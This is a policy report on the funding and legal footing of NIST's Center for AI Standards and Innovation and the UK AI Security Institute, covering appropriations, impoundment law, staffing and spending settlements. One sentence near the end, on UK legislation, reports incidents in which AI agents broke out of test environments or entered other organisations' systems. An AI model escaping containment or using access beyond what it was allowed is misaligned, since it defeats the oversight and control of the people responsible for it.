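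A cut of $1 million to CAISI would be enough to require notice if the centre counts as a programme in its own right. Appropriators tend to define "programme" broadly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* covers other agencies, but it defines a programme as any item with a dollar amount in an act or its accompanying reports, and CAISI would meet that definition. The duty is only to notify, so an administration could still send its letter, wait 15 days and make the cut.

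The rest of the arrangement depends on the goodwill of administrations, and some have tested it. In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to disregard earmarks that appeared only in committee reports. More recently, senators have accused the current administration of ignoring limits they had placed on cuts within the National Science Foundation, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The advocacy group considers new reporting requirements in the Senate's latest drafts a partial response. CAISI is in less danger at present because the White House is asking for more money than Congress has so far provided, but the danger would grow under an administration that disliked the centre.

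### Where the FY2027 bills stand

The House Appropriations Committee acted first, approving its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, as it announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). A month earlier, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members had urged the committee's leaders to fund NIST's AI work in full.

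H.R. 8845 gives no figure for CAISI and, as is usual, leaves such details to the committee's report. Transformer's account of the negotiations over H.R. 9363 mentions a $20 million limit for CAISI that House appropriators had set. If that was also their figure for FY2027, they were willing to double the centre's budget but not to meet the president's request.

Giving CAISI another $10 million or $16 million would mean deeper cuts to NIST's other laboratories, because the laboratories' total funding is falling. The committee's bill provides $725 million for them, excluding earmarks, which is $119 million less than in FY2026 and $4 million less than the president requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. NIST's managers therefore have a reason to spend less on the centre than the "up to" wording allows.

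The Senate took six months longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five bills on 12 November, including the one for NIST, which was still a draft for members and staff to use before a committee vote. A half-finished June date at the top suggests that the committee had meant to act before the summer. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion and mentions AI as one of the fields the money should support, but it gives no sum for CAISI. The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also supports AI research at NIST in general terms, alongside quantum science and weather research.

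The House and Senate have yet to reconcile their versions, and the final explanatory statement will set CAISI's figure. Neither party's appropriators have attacked the centre. The ceiling will most likely fall between the present $10 million and the $27 million request, but the same forecast would have been reasonable in 2024, before the full-year resolution left the institute's funding unchanged.

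That outcome is possible again. The current stopgap expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The amendment also contains full-year appropriations for Congress, military construction and veterans, but NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department would remain on the stopgap.

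### What a continuing resolution does to a unit due to grow

A continuing resolution holds funding at last year's rate for as long as it lasts, which does little harm to an office that plans to do the same work with the same people but more to one that plans to expand. It also normally bars agencies from starting activities that had no funding the previous year. CAISI already tests AI models, so it could probably do more testing, but an entirely new line of work might have to wait.

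If Congress extends the stopgap to 19 March, it will have covered 170 days of the fiscal year. CAISI would receive about $4.7 million for that period at its current $10 million a year, compared with $12.6 million at the rate in the president's request. The difference of nearly $8 million is about 80% of the centre's current annual budget.

A later appropriation could make up the money but not the lost working time. NIST requested 34 new posts but counted them as 25 full-time employees in the first year, because filling them takes time. That implies an average start date around New Year. If Congress provided the money on 20 March and all 34 recruits started that day, they would count as about 18 full-time employees for the fiscal year, which ends in September. Federal hiring is much slower, so the real figure would be lower.

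Buying things is quicker than hiring, and pay and benefits make up only about $5 million of the $16 million increase. Most of the rest is for contracts, equipment and communications. NIST could sign many of those contracts in the summer and, since its laboratory money doesn't normally expire, carry the remainder into FY2028. CAISI's managers would therefore not face the rush to spend before 30 September that late appropriations cause elsewhere in government. They would still have gone half the year without knowing whether to prepare for a budget of $10 million, $20 million or $27 million.

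The stopgap funds the rest of NIST at a higher rate than either of the main proposals from the spring. Excluding earmarks, the laboratories received $844 million in FY2026. For FY2027, the president requested $729 million and the House committee offered $725 million. A full year at the FY2026 rate would give the laboratories over $110 million more than the president requested, but CAISI would get $17 million less than he requested for it. NIST's leadership could use some of the laboratories' extra money to cover CAISI's shortfall. *Lincoln* suggests that no court would stop this, though NIST would have to notify the appropriators and justify exceeding the $10 million they had allowed.

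Congress can also exempt a programme from the flat rate. The December text, for example, would fund rural housing vouchers at a rate of $78 million a year, provide more than $8 billion for an extra Virginia-class submarine, and let NASA redirect some of its exploration money to work on the lunar surface. Officials call these exceptions anomalies, and the White House usually sends Congress a list of the ones it wants. One sentence giving CAISI a rate of $27 million would be law, unlike the present "up to $10,000,000", and would let the centre begin to grow during a stopgap.

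## Proposed cuts, withheld money and lost staff at NIST

The account that funds CAISI also pays for atomic clocks, cybersecurity standards and a neutron research laboratory, so the centre's prospects depend partly on what happens to the rest of NIST. President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the agency's own programmes by more than a quarter. Congress rejected most of the first cut and has yet to decide on the second. But a president can also shrink an agency in several ways that need no vote, and NIST's laboratories had 343 fewer posts in FY2026 than in FY2024, a fall of 12 per cent.

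### The size of the proposed cuts

For FY2026 the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the decrease at about $628 million, or 43 per cent, from the $1,460 million Congress appropriated for FY2024. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported a cut of $325 million, which is 28 per cent of the $1,157 million NIST received in FY2025.

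Both percentages are correct, but they use different base years. Congress included $303 million of earmarks in FY2024 and dropped them in FY2025. NIST's own programmes had $1,157 million in both years, so 28 per cent is the better measure of what the agency itself would have lost.

The White House said the $325 million it proposed to cut had been funding a "radical climate agenda". The request would have ended NIST's greenhouse gas measurement programme, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Federal budget 2026 overview*. But $175 million of the cut would have come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the advisory network for small manufacturers. The other $150 million would have come from the laboratories, where NIST planned to reduce or end work on subjects including atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics and health science. The laboratories would have lost 579 posts.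 No part of NIST was due for an increase, and the proposal did not appear to address the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

For FY2027 the president requested $853.9 million for NIST, slightly more than the previous year's request but 54 per cent less than the FY2026 appropriation of $1,847.1 million. Earmarks, which made up $663.2 million of that appropriation, again account for much of the cut. Without them, NIST's budget would fall by 28 per cent, from $1,183.9 million to $853.9 million. APS News (2026) gives the same percentage. A physicist's blog post, *FY27 presidential budget request* (2026), put the cut at 84 per cent by dividing a fall that included earmarks by a budget that excluded them.

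Two sets of slides by Gates and Szakal, from March and June 2026, give the figures for each account:

| $ million | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
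| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,183.9 | 853.9 | 1,025.2 |

### A growing AI line in shrinking laboratories

The FY2027 request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14 per cent but raise its AI funding by 30 per cent. Funding for the laboratories' other work would fall by 17 per cent on average. Biotechnology would lose about a third of its budget and quantum science slightly less, although the administration counts both among its priorities. Cybersecurity and privacy funding would fall only slightly, from $88 million to $85 million. The largest cut in dollars, about $49 million, would be to basic measurement science, NIST's core mission.

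NIST planned to keep all the posts in those laboratories and save on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment instead. Pay and benefits would therefore rise from about 53 per cent of the laboratories' budget, excluding earmarks, to 63 per cent.

The proposal would give CAISI more money and staff but weaken other parts of NIST that it may rely on. CAISI tests models for biological risks, and NIST's biologists, whom its staff might want to consult, would have a third less funding. CAISI would also need NIST's central offices, which handle recruitment, purchasing and computer systems, to fill its new posts and sign its new contracts. NIST's buildings budget would fall by $40 million to $87.8 million. According to Gates and Szakal, annual running costs take $53.8 million of that, which leaves $34 million for roofs, lifts, ventilation and emergency repairs on ageing campuses.

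This would probably harm CAISI less than it would harm a physics laboratory, since testing a model mostly takes computing power and skilled people. Its work on guidelines and standards would suffer more, because it shares that work with other parts of NIST.

Being the only favourite also carries a political risk. The White House apparently overlooked the institute in May 2025, then in April 2026 made it the only NIST programme it wanted to expand. Another administration could reverse that just as quickly. AI researchers elsewhere in NIST might then take over some of CAISI's work, but they would have gained nothing from the years of growth.

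### How Congress responded

In July 2025 a House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST in FY2026. About $273 million of the $980 million in its laboratory account was for earmarks, which left $707 million for the laboratories, the same amount the president had requested. MeriTalk reported that the panel had decided to "toss aside" the president's cuts, which was true of the manufacturing network but not of the laboratories.

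Senate appropriators wanted to keep NIST's research funding flat and spend 46 per cent more on its buildings, the American Ceramic Society reported. The final act largely followed the Senate's plan, cutting the laboratories' budget by $13 million, or 1.5 per cent, and raising the buildings budget by the full 46 per cent.

The House did much the same for FY2027. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the pattern across several science agencies, and NIST's total fits it. Excluding earmarks, the House bill would give the agency $171 million more than the president requested. All of the increase comes from restoring the manufacturing network's $175 million, and the laboratories would get slightly less than the president requested.

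The manufacturing network has centres in all 50 states, so most members of Congress have constituents who use it, while NIST's main laboratories are in Maryland and Colorado. House appropriators have twice protected the manufacturing programme and accepted the president's figure for research. Only the Senate's resistance kept the FY2026 laboratory cut out of the final act. Like the laboratories, CAISI has no network of local beneficiaries, so its support in Congress depends on members who care about AI policy.

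### From an appropriation to a signed contract

An appropriation passes through several offices before a NIST scientist can use it. OMB first apportions it, setting how much the agency may commit in each quarter or on each project. An official who exceeds that amount breaks the Antideficiency Act. The Commerce Department passes the money on to NIST, whose managers draw up a spending plan. Officials at any stage can ask questions, attach conditions or act slowly.

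NIST's FY2026 appropriation became law in January 2026. Gates and Szakal listed the agency's spending plan as under review on 27 March, with almost half the fiscal year gone, and again on 16 June. The June slide is weaker evidence of a continuing delay because it shows the whole budget cycle, including stages that had already finished. NIST could normally still commit whatever money OMB had apportioned during the review, unless the apportionment required officials to approve the plan first.

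#### When a delay breaks the law

Congress limited the president's power to withhold money in 1974, after President Richard Nixon refused to spend some of what it had appropriated. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains the two procedures that the law allows. One is a deferral, in which the president delays spending to prepare for contingencies, to make savings or because another law permits it. Disagreeing with the programme is not a valid reason. A deferral cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year.

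A rescission cancels the money permanently, and the president may propose one for any reason, including policy. The administration can then withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. After that, it must release the money unless Congress has passed a bill approving the cancellation. Both procedures require a special message to Congress.

The law does not cover some delays in spending. GAO's *Department of the Interior* considered a 30-day pause in a water-recycling programme. The department had since released the money and planned to use all of it in time, so GAO treated the pause as an ordinary programmatic delay. But GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) found a violation involving grants for school buildings, because officials had held back that year's money for policy reasons and it was unclear whether they would resume spending.

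By that test, a two-month review of NIST's spending plan would be lawful if officials were checking the details, but not if they were holding the money back because they disliked the research. Gates and Szakal gave no reason for the review.

The act also does not protect CAISI's share of the laboratory account. If NIST gave that money to its quantum researchers and they spent it, the money would not count as withheld.

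Enforcement is slow even when the violation is clear. GAO can sue to make an agency release money, but a spokesperson called that a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*. Of the ten recent decisions GAO lists, four found violations, four found none and two had mixed findings.

### The pocket rescission

In July 2025 Congress passed a rescission bill that Trump had requested through the ordinary procedure in the 1974 act, the first such success for a president since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). A month later the administration tried a more aggressive approach.

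In late August 2025 Trump proposed to cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid, much of which would expire on 30 September, before the 45-day period ended. The administration said it could withhold the money for the full period, even if Congress did nothing and the money expired. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission, after the pocket veto, in which a president lets a bill die by not signing it before Congress adjourns.

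GAO considers the tactic illegal. It concluded in 2018 that the act does not let a president shorten the time for which Congress has made money available. GAO acknowledges that its position has changed in response to Supreme Court cases and amendments to the act.

Humanitarian groups challenged the cancellation in court. States United's *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts* reports that on 3 September District Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to spend the money by the end of the month, saying there was "not a plausible interpretation of the statutes" that would justify withholding it. An appeals court refused to lift his order, but the Supreme Court paused it on 26 September, four days before the money expired.

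The administration had argued that the 1974 act leaves disputes over pocket rescissions to Congress and the president and so prevents private groups from suing. The Court found this persuasive enough to let the freeze continue while the case went on, but it did not rule that the tactic is legal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical account from October 2026, notes that no court has yet ruled for the administration on that question. In practice, though, the money was lost. If the Court eventually accepts the procedural argument, GAO could be almost the only body able to sue under the act, and it has been reluctant to do so.

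Trump proposed another pocket rescission on 25 September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left and the House already out of session. It would cancel $810 million for domestic programmes, more than half of it for the Office of Refugee Resettlement, as Schneid (2026) reported in *What Is a ‘Pocket Rescission’?*. GAO objected within days, and opponents have gone to court. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the late announcement undermines the administration's defence, because Congress and the president can hardly settle a dispute between themselves when Congress has no time to act.

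NIST is less exposed to this tactic than most agencies because the annual appropriations act makes its laboratory money "available until expended". If the president proposed cancelling CAISI's $10 million in late September, he could withhold it for 45 days, but he would then have to release it unless Congress agreed to the cancellation, and NIST could still spend it. If Congress instead set a one-year limit, perhaps to encourage faster spending, CAISI's money would become vulnerable every September.

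However, when money has no spending deadline, nobody has to decide by 30 September whether to use it, so a delay can continue without an obvious moment at which Congress has lost something. A large unspent balance also gives appropriators a reason to provide less the next year.

### The AI money that NIST did not commit in FY2025

NIST's AI programme left almost $13 million, a quarter of its money, uncommitted in FY2025. There are several innocent explanations for this, though a balance that large looks suspicious in a field the administration calls a priority.

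One possibility is that NIST carried the unspent FY2025 money into the following year. Its planned AI commitments for FY2026 exceeded that year's appropriation by $14 million, slightly more than the amount left over. If NIST kept to that plan, the programme was delayed but lost no money.

Another possible explanation is that Congress settled the FY2025 budget only in March 2025, halfway through the fiscal year. But NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes faced the same delay and committed 97 and 98 per cent of their money.

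Vacancies don't explain the difference either. The AI programme's staff time in FY2025 equalled 83 per cent of its posts, the same ratio as in quantum science, biotechnology and the laboratories as a whole. The ratios are so uniform that NIST appears to have calculated many of the figures with a formula. If it did, they are weak evidence of how many AI posts were really empty.

Accounting may be part of the explanation. NIST introduced its current programme categories with the FY2027 budget and had to sort its FY2025 spending into them, so it could have counted some AI work under another heading. The basic measurement programme, for instance, committed $7 million more than its appropriation in FY2025, though it also had its own leftover money to spend.

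Delayed contracts and grants are perhaps the most likely cause. NIST expected its spending on outside services for AI, quantum and biotechnology combined to rise from $8.6 million in FY2025 to $62.7 million in FY2026, and its grants in those fields to more than double. Within a year, the AI institute also lost its director, waited months for a decision on its future and received a new name and mission in June. Its managers would have had good reason to put off large contracts. An official may have told them to, but NIST's figures contain no evidence of this.

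#### A clearer case in the same agency

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership also committed about 77 per cent of its FY2025 money, $133.9 million of $175 million. On 10 October 2025 NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote in a letter that the agency had decided to end the programme because it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities". IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reported that some centres had already cut staff while they waited for payments. When the magazine asked about the letter, a NIST spokesperson pointed to the president's FY2026 request, which included no money for the programme.

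Three months later Congress appropriated another $175 million. Yet in April 2026 centres in at least eight states still had no contracts, according to IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* (2026). NIST's budget submission that month showed $222 million of planned commitments for the programme in FY2026, including leftover money, so at least on paper the agency planned to do as Congress wished.

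In a similar case in 2006, GAO objected when agencies withheld money because they expected Congress to approve rescissions the president had proposed. A budget request for the following year gives an agency even less reason to hold money back.

### Lost staff and lost weeks

The administration began reducing NIST's staff before Congress received the FY2026 request. Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Eight days later, the administration offered most federal employees pay until 30 September if they agreed to resign. In February it told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in the job and have little protection from dismissal.

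The AI Safety Institute was especially vulnerable because it was barely a year old and most of its recruits were new to government. The press reported in February that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees and that the institute would be among the units worst affected. NIST reportedly dismissed 73 in early March. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February. NIST's budget documents don't list the institute's losses separately.

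Staff time across NIST's laboratories fell 16 per cent, from the equivalent of 2,650 full-time employees in FY2024 to 2,218 in FY2025. The 2024 figure comes from NIST's budget for that year and may be higher than the number who actually worked there, which would exaggerate the fall. But people who accepted the resignation offer could stay on the payroll until September without working, so the 2025 figure probably overstates how many scientists were still at work.

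The number of posts fell too, from 2,793 in FY2024 to 2,450 in FY2026. The loss of 343 posts was about 59% of the 579 that the president had asked Congress to remove, even though Congress had refused almost all of the accompanying laboratory cut. Some of the posts were probably vacant already, since NIST's stated plan was to eliminate empty ones first. The AI programme, however, grew from 81 posts to 93 between FY2025 and FY2026.

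Impoundment law offers little protection against staff losses like these. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the National Weather Service, which is also part of the Commerce Department, was impounding money by leaving jobs unfilled. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2020) concluded that a delay in filling vacancies is not an impoundment unless someone is withholding the money. GAO found no instruction to withhold it, and the service had committed almost all of its main appropriation. GAO also found no violation in a 2025 case about layoffs at three oversight offices in the Department of Homeland Security.

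An agency can therefore lose staff without breaking the law if it spends the savings on something else. If it leaves the savings unspent, GAO has a reason to investigate, though NIST could reply that its laboratory funding never expires and that it plans to spend the money later. In October 2025, Trump replaced the hiring freeze with a system in which senior appointees approve new hires, so the White House can still control staffing without changing agencies' budgets.

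#### The shutdown of autumn 2025

NIST next lost working time during the 43-day lapse in funding that began on 1 October 2025, when it had to send most of its staff home. The law that ended the shutdown guaranteed them back pay. NIST's laboratories spend about $450 million a year on pay and benefits, or roughly $53 million over 43 days, so the government paid staff tens of millions of dollars for time when they were not allowed to work.

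Agencies may continue some work during a shutdown with money left over from earlier years. NIST's laboratories had $81 million of it, about five weeks of normal spending, but managers had already planned to use it for other things.

The shutdown took almost 12 per cent of the year from the laboratories, but no budget table lists it as a cut, because the full-year appropriation arrived in January and the employees were paid. The lost time is especially serious for a body that tests AI models. Developers do not postpone releases during a shutdown, so an evaluation that comes two months late may cover a model that its developer has already replaced.

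### Who should control the money

In *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* (2016), Eloise Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown University, described how presidents use budgets to steer agencies. Legal scholars had concentrated on how the White House reviews regulations, and Pasachoff argued that they had neglected the OMB officials who handle agencies' budgets. She identified seven ways these officials influence policy. Some apply while an agency prepares its request, such as OMB's instructions and its power to approve what the agency sends to Congress. Others apply after Congress has provided the money, such as apportionment, or come through OMB's oversight of agency management.

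Her main concern was accountability. Apportionment decisions look technical, outsiders rarely learn who made them, and many of the people involved are unknown to the public. She thought OMB's role helped coordinate the government and did not want to abolish it, but she called for more openness and closer oversight by Congress.

NIST's experience supports much of her account. The agency's proposals to OMB are confidential, its spending plan went through a review that nobody explained in public, and its spokesperson cited a mere request as grounds for closing a programme. Congress has since made one part of the process more open by requiring OMB to publish its apportionments. In March 2025 OMB took down the website where it posted them, then restored it that August after watchdog groups sued and won. Anyone can now check whether OMB has attached conditions to NIST's money, although an apportionment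 covers a whole account and would probably not mention CAISI.

There is a respectable case for presidential control over spending. Voters choose a president partly for his priorities, and a president who could not move money towards them would have little to offer. NIST's physicists have no permanent claim to a fixed share of the budget, and if AI has become more urgent than neutron research, someone has to make that judgment. CAISI's best chance of growing comes from this power. It also makes little sense for agencies to spend every dollar regardless of need, which is why the 1974 act allows deferrals to save money.

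These arguments justify budget requests, which are public and which Congress can reject, as it mostly did for FY2026. They are much less convincing as a defence of withholding money, because voters elect Congress too, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide appropriations. A president who objects to a spending bill can veto it, but Trump signed the FY2026 act, which included $175 million for the manufacturing network. A president who could sign such an act and then decline to spend the parts he disliked would have a line-item veto. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the president that power.

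## The UK institute's move from £100 million to a four-year settlement

British ministers could cut the AI Security Institute's budget by giving it a smaller share of its department's total, without a rescission or a lapse in funding. They can also raise its budget without a separate vote, and in October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for it. The institute has a spending plan that runs to March 2030, which CAISI has never had, but ministers can change the plan whenever they want.

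### The £100 million of 2023

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Rishi Sunak's government gave it £100 million in initial funding and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its jobs were to research the safety of advanced models, find uses for AI in public services, and build up Britain's own AI capabilities. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept only the safety research. DSIT, the science department, kept the other two jobs, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

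The £100 million is therefore a poor baseline for judging later budgets. It was start-up money for a wider programme, not an annual budget. Spread evenly over the two financial years to March 2025, it would have come to £50 million a year, including money for work the institute did not do. Comparing the full £100 million with the present £60 million a year wrongly suggests a 40 per cent cut.

When ministers founded the institute, they undertook in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to fund it each year for the rest of the decade at the taskforce's 2024/25 level, provided it could show that it still needed that much public money. The UK government's press announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was vaguer. In it, Sunak promised to invest in safe AI development "for the rest of the decade" as part of the government's wider research spending.

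The condition made it easy for any later government to withdraw the funding, since ministers themselves would judge whether the institute still needed it. The promise also ran far beyond the existing Spending Review, which had set departments' budgets only up to March 2025. A general election had to take place before the end of January 2025, so Sunak was in effect promising money that a later government would have to provide.

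Labour won that election in July 2024 and kept the institute going. It is harder to establish how much the institute has spent each year since 2023 than how much ministers planned. Because the institute is part of a department, it does not have to publish its own accounts, and its costs are included in much larger totals. DSIT warned that its published plans "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data", where outturn is the Treasury's term for what a department actually spent. A large underspend at the institute, or a transfer of its money to another programme, could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

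### Four years at £60 million

The Treasury completed its next Spending Review in June 2025, and in DSIT's plan that October the institute's budget fell from £66 million to a flat £60 million a year.

The Treasury measures the effect of inflation on such a budget with the GDP deflator, a broad index of prices across the economy. In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expected the index to rise by close to 2 per cent a year over the period. The table uses exactly 2 per cent.

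| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | Value in 2025/26 prices | Cash needed to match 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 240 | 228.5 | 277.5 |

The final year's £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16 per cent less than the starting budget of £66 million. The initial drop to £60 million accounts for 9 of those 16 percentage points, and inflation for the other 7. Keeping the institute's buying power at its 2025/26 level would have required about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the government planned. If inflation averaged 3 per cent instead, the final budget would be worth 19 per cent less than the starting budget.

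A general price index may also be the wrong measure for this institute. Its main costs are specialist staff and computing, and it recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies. If specialists' pay rises faster than other prices, £60 million will buy less expertise each year than the table implies. Computing costs are harder to predict, because the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall while newer models tend to need more of it for testing.

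DSIT said it aimed to maintain current operations, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate 9 per cent cut unless the £66 million included some one-off costs. The department gave no reason for the cut.

Under the same plan, DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than inflation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, would go from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and DSIT said it would look for chances to give ARIA more. The National Measurement System, the nearest British equivalent of NIST's laboratories, would get 12 per cent more by 2029/30. Only two of the nine budget lines would be lower in the plan's final year than in 2025/26. These were the AI Security Institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, which was falling mainly because a temporary scheme was ending.

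The department still had money to allocate. Its plan covered £55.4 billion of a £58.5 billion research budget and left £3.1 billion, about thirteen times the institute's four-year allocation, for programmes whose details it had not settled. In October 2025, then, ministers valued the institute enough to keep it but did not plan for it to grow.

### What the settlement binds

A Spending Review is an agreement inside government, not an act of Parliament. DSIT, rather than the Treasury, set the institute's own figure, and DSIT could change it.

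The institute's settlement covers four years because government accounts treat research and development as capital spending, on the grounds that knowledge lasts, as buildings do. The 2025 spending review set capital budgets for four years and day-to-day budgets for three, up to March 2029. A researcher's salary at the institute can therefore come from a capital budget, while a policy adviser's salary elsewhere in the same department usually comes from the day-to-day budget.

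Parliament still has to authorise the spending every year. In the winter before a financial year begins, MPs approve an advance, called the Vote on Account, that keeps departments running until the summer. The government presents its full Estimates in the spring, and an act approving them normally passes in July. Supplementary Estimates, presented early in the next calendar year, can change the totals for the financial year about to end. MPs may vote to reduce an Estimate but not to increase one.

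In practice, this annual vote is close to a formality. The Commons last refused part of an Estimate in 1919, when MPs objected to paying for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. Governments normally have a majority, and one that could not pass its Estimates would probably fall. The institute therefore avoids the funding lapses and stopgap funding that have repeatedly disrupted NIST.

But ministers who change their minds about funding face much less resistance than an American president does. An Estimate is a ceiling, so a department may spend less than Parliament has approved, and Britain has no equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act to make it spend the rest. If officials cut the institute from £60 million to £40 million and moved the difference to another research programme, they would not normally need a new vote in Parliament. If MPs noticed the change, they could question the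 minister afterwards.

Keir Starmer's government also planned to hold a Spending Review every two years, with the next in 2027. That review could revise the institute's budget for 2028/29 and 2029/30, so only the first two years of the four-year settlement were likely to remain unchanged.

### The supercomputer that Labour cancelled

The fate of the Sunak government's computing plans shows that a ministerial promise is unreliable without a budget. In 2023 the Conservatives chose the University of Edinburgh to host an exascale supercomputer, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second, at a cost of about £800 million. They also promised £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource, a network of public computers for AI researchers. The new institute was to have priority access to such public computing.

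In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour ministers withdrew both commitments, worth a combined £1.3 billion. They said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside money for them. The university had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine.

Labour kept the parts of the programme that already had funding, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the Conservatives had announced in September 2023. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million, ten months after cancelling it. A research group that had planned its work around the first announcement would still have had to start again.

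Like the promise to Edinburgh, the 2023 promise to the institute came from a government near the end of its term and depended on money from a future Spending Review. Labour kept the promise to the institute but dropped the one to Edinburgh. The institute had staff at work, its annual cost was small, and Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the most powerful models, which would require people who understood them. These were good political reasons to keep the institute, but they would not have helped it under a government with different priorities.

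The 2025 settlement is stronger than either promise because the money is inside a department's agreed spending limits. Cancelling it would mean taking funds from an existing budget, which is more visible than declining to provide new money. A prime minister can still cancel it. Starmer's government had set money aside for a digital identity scheme and was already rolling it out when Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026, without a change of governing party. Burnham scrapped the scheme in his first week, as Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

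### How ministers pay for a body with no statute

A rule in *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for officials, appears to count against the institute. Parliament's annual spending act authorises departments to spend, but a department should normally also have a specific statute for any function that continues from year to year. The rule goes back to a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending. The committee did not want ministers to use the annual act, which MPs barely debate, to set up permanent services that Parliament had never properly considered.

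The handbook allows exceptions for temporary schemes of up to two years and for continuing services that cost less than about £2 million a year. The institute has existed for three years and its annual cost is at least thirty times that limit, so neither exception can cover it.

However, the institute doesn't need its own act as long as a general power covers what it does. The most likely one is in the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers carry out or support scientific research and spread the results. Departments have used that power for decades to fund research of all kinds. Ministers can also hire staff, rent offices and sign contracts under the government's ordinary legal powers. CAISI similarly relies on NIST's general powers.

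Such general powers suit a research body better than a regulator. In the founding paper, DSIT stressed that the institute would not determine regulation or be responsible for decisions to release models. Testing a model that a company has volunteered is research. Whatever the institute's budget, ministers would need a new act to let it demand access to a model or forbid its release.

The Treasury's rule also concerns good conduct between government and Parliament more than strict law. The department's most senior official must be satisfied that its spending is proper, and can ask a minister for a written instruction if it is not. Nobody appears to have questioned the institute's spending on these grounds. A future official who wanted to close the institute could cite its lack of a statute, but ministers could close it without that argument.

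### Plans for a statute, as of December 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. After taking office, it repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the planned law would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation with its own leadership and some independence from ministers.

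Two years later, ministers have not introduced such a bill. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reported in October that the government had instead taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules about AI, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used them. Those powers do not change the institute's legal position.

Ministers sounded more willing to legislate in the autumn, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments or entered other organisations' systems. In a September letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The next month, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary".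 The measures that accompanied the speech were narrower. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would explore changes to a cyber security bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but did not propose a statute for the institute.

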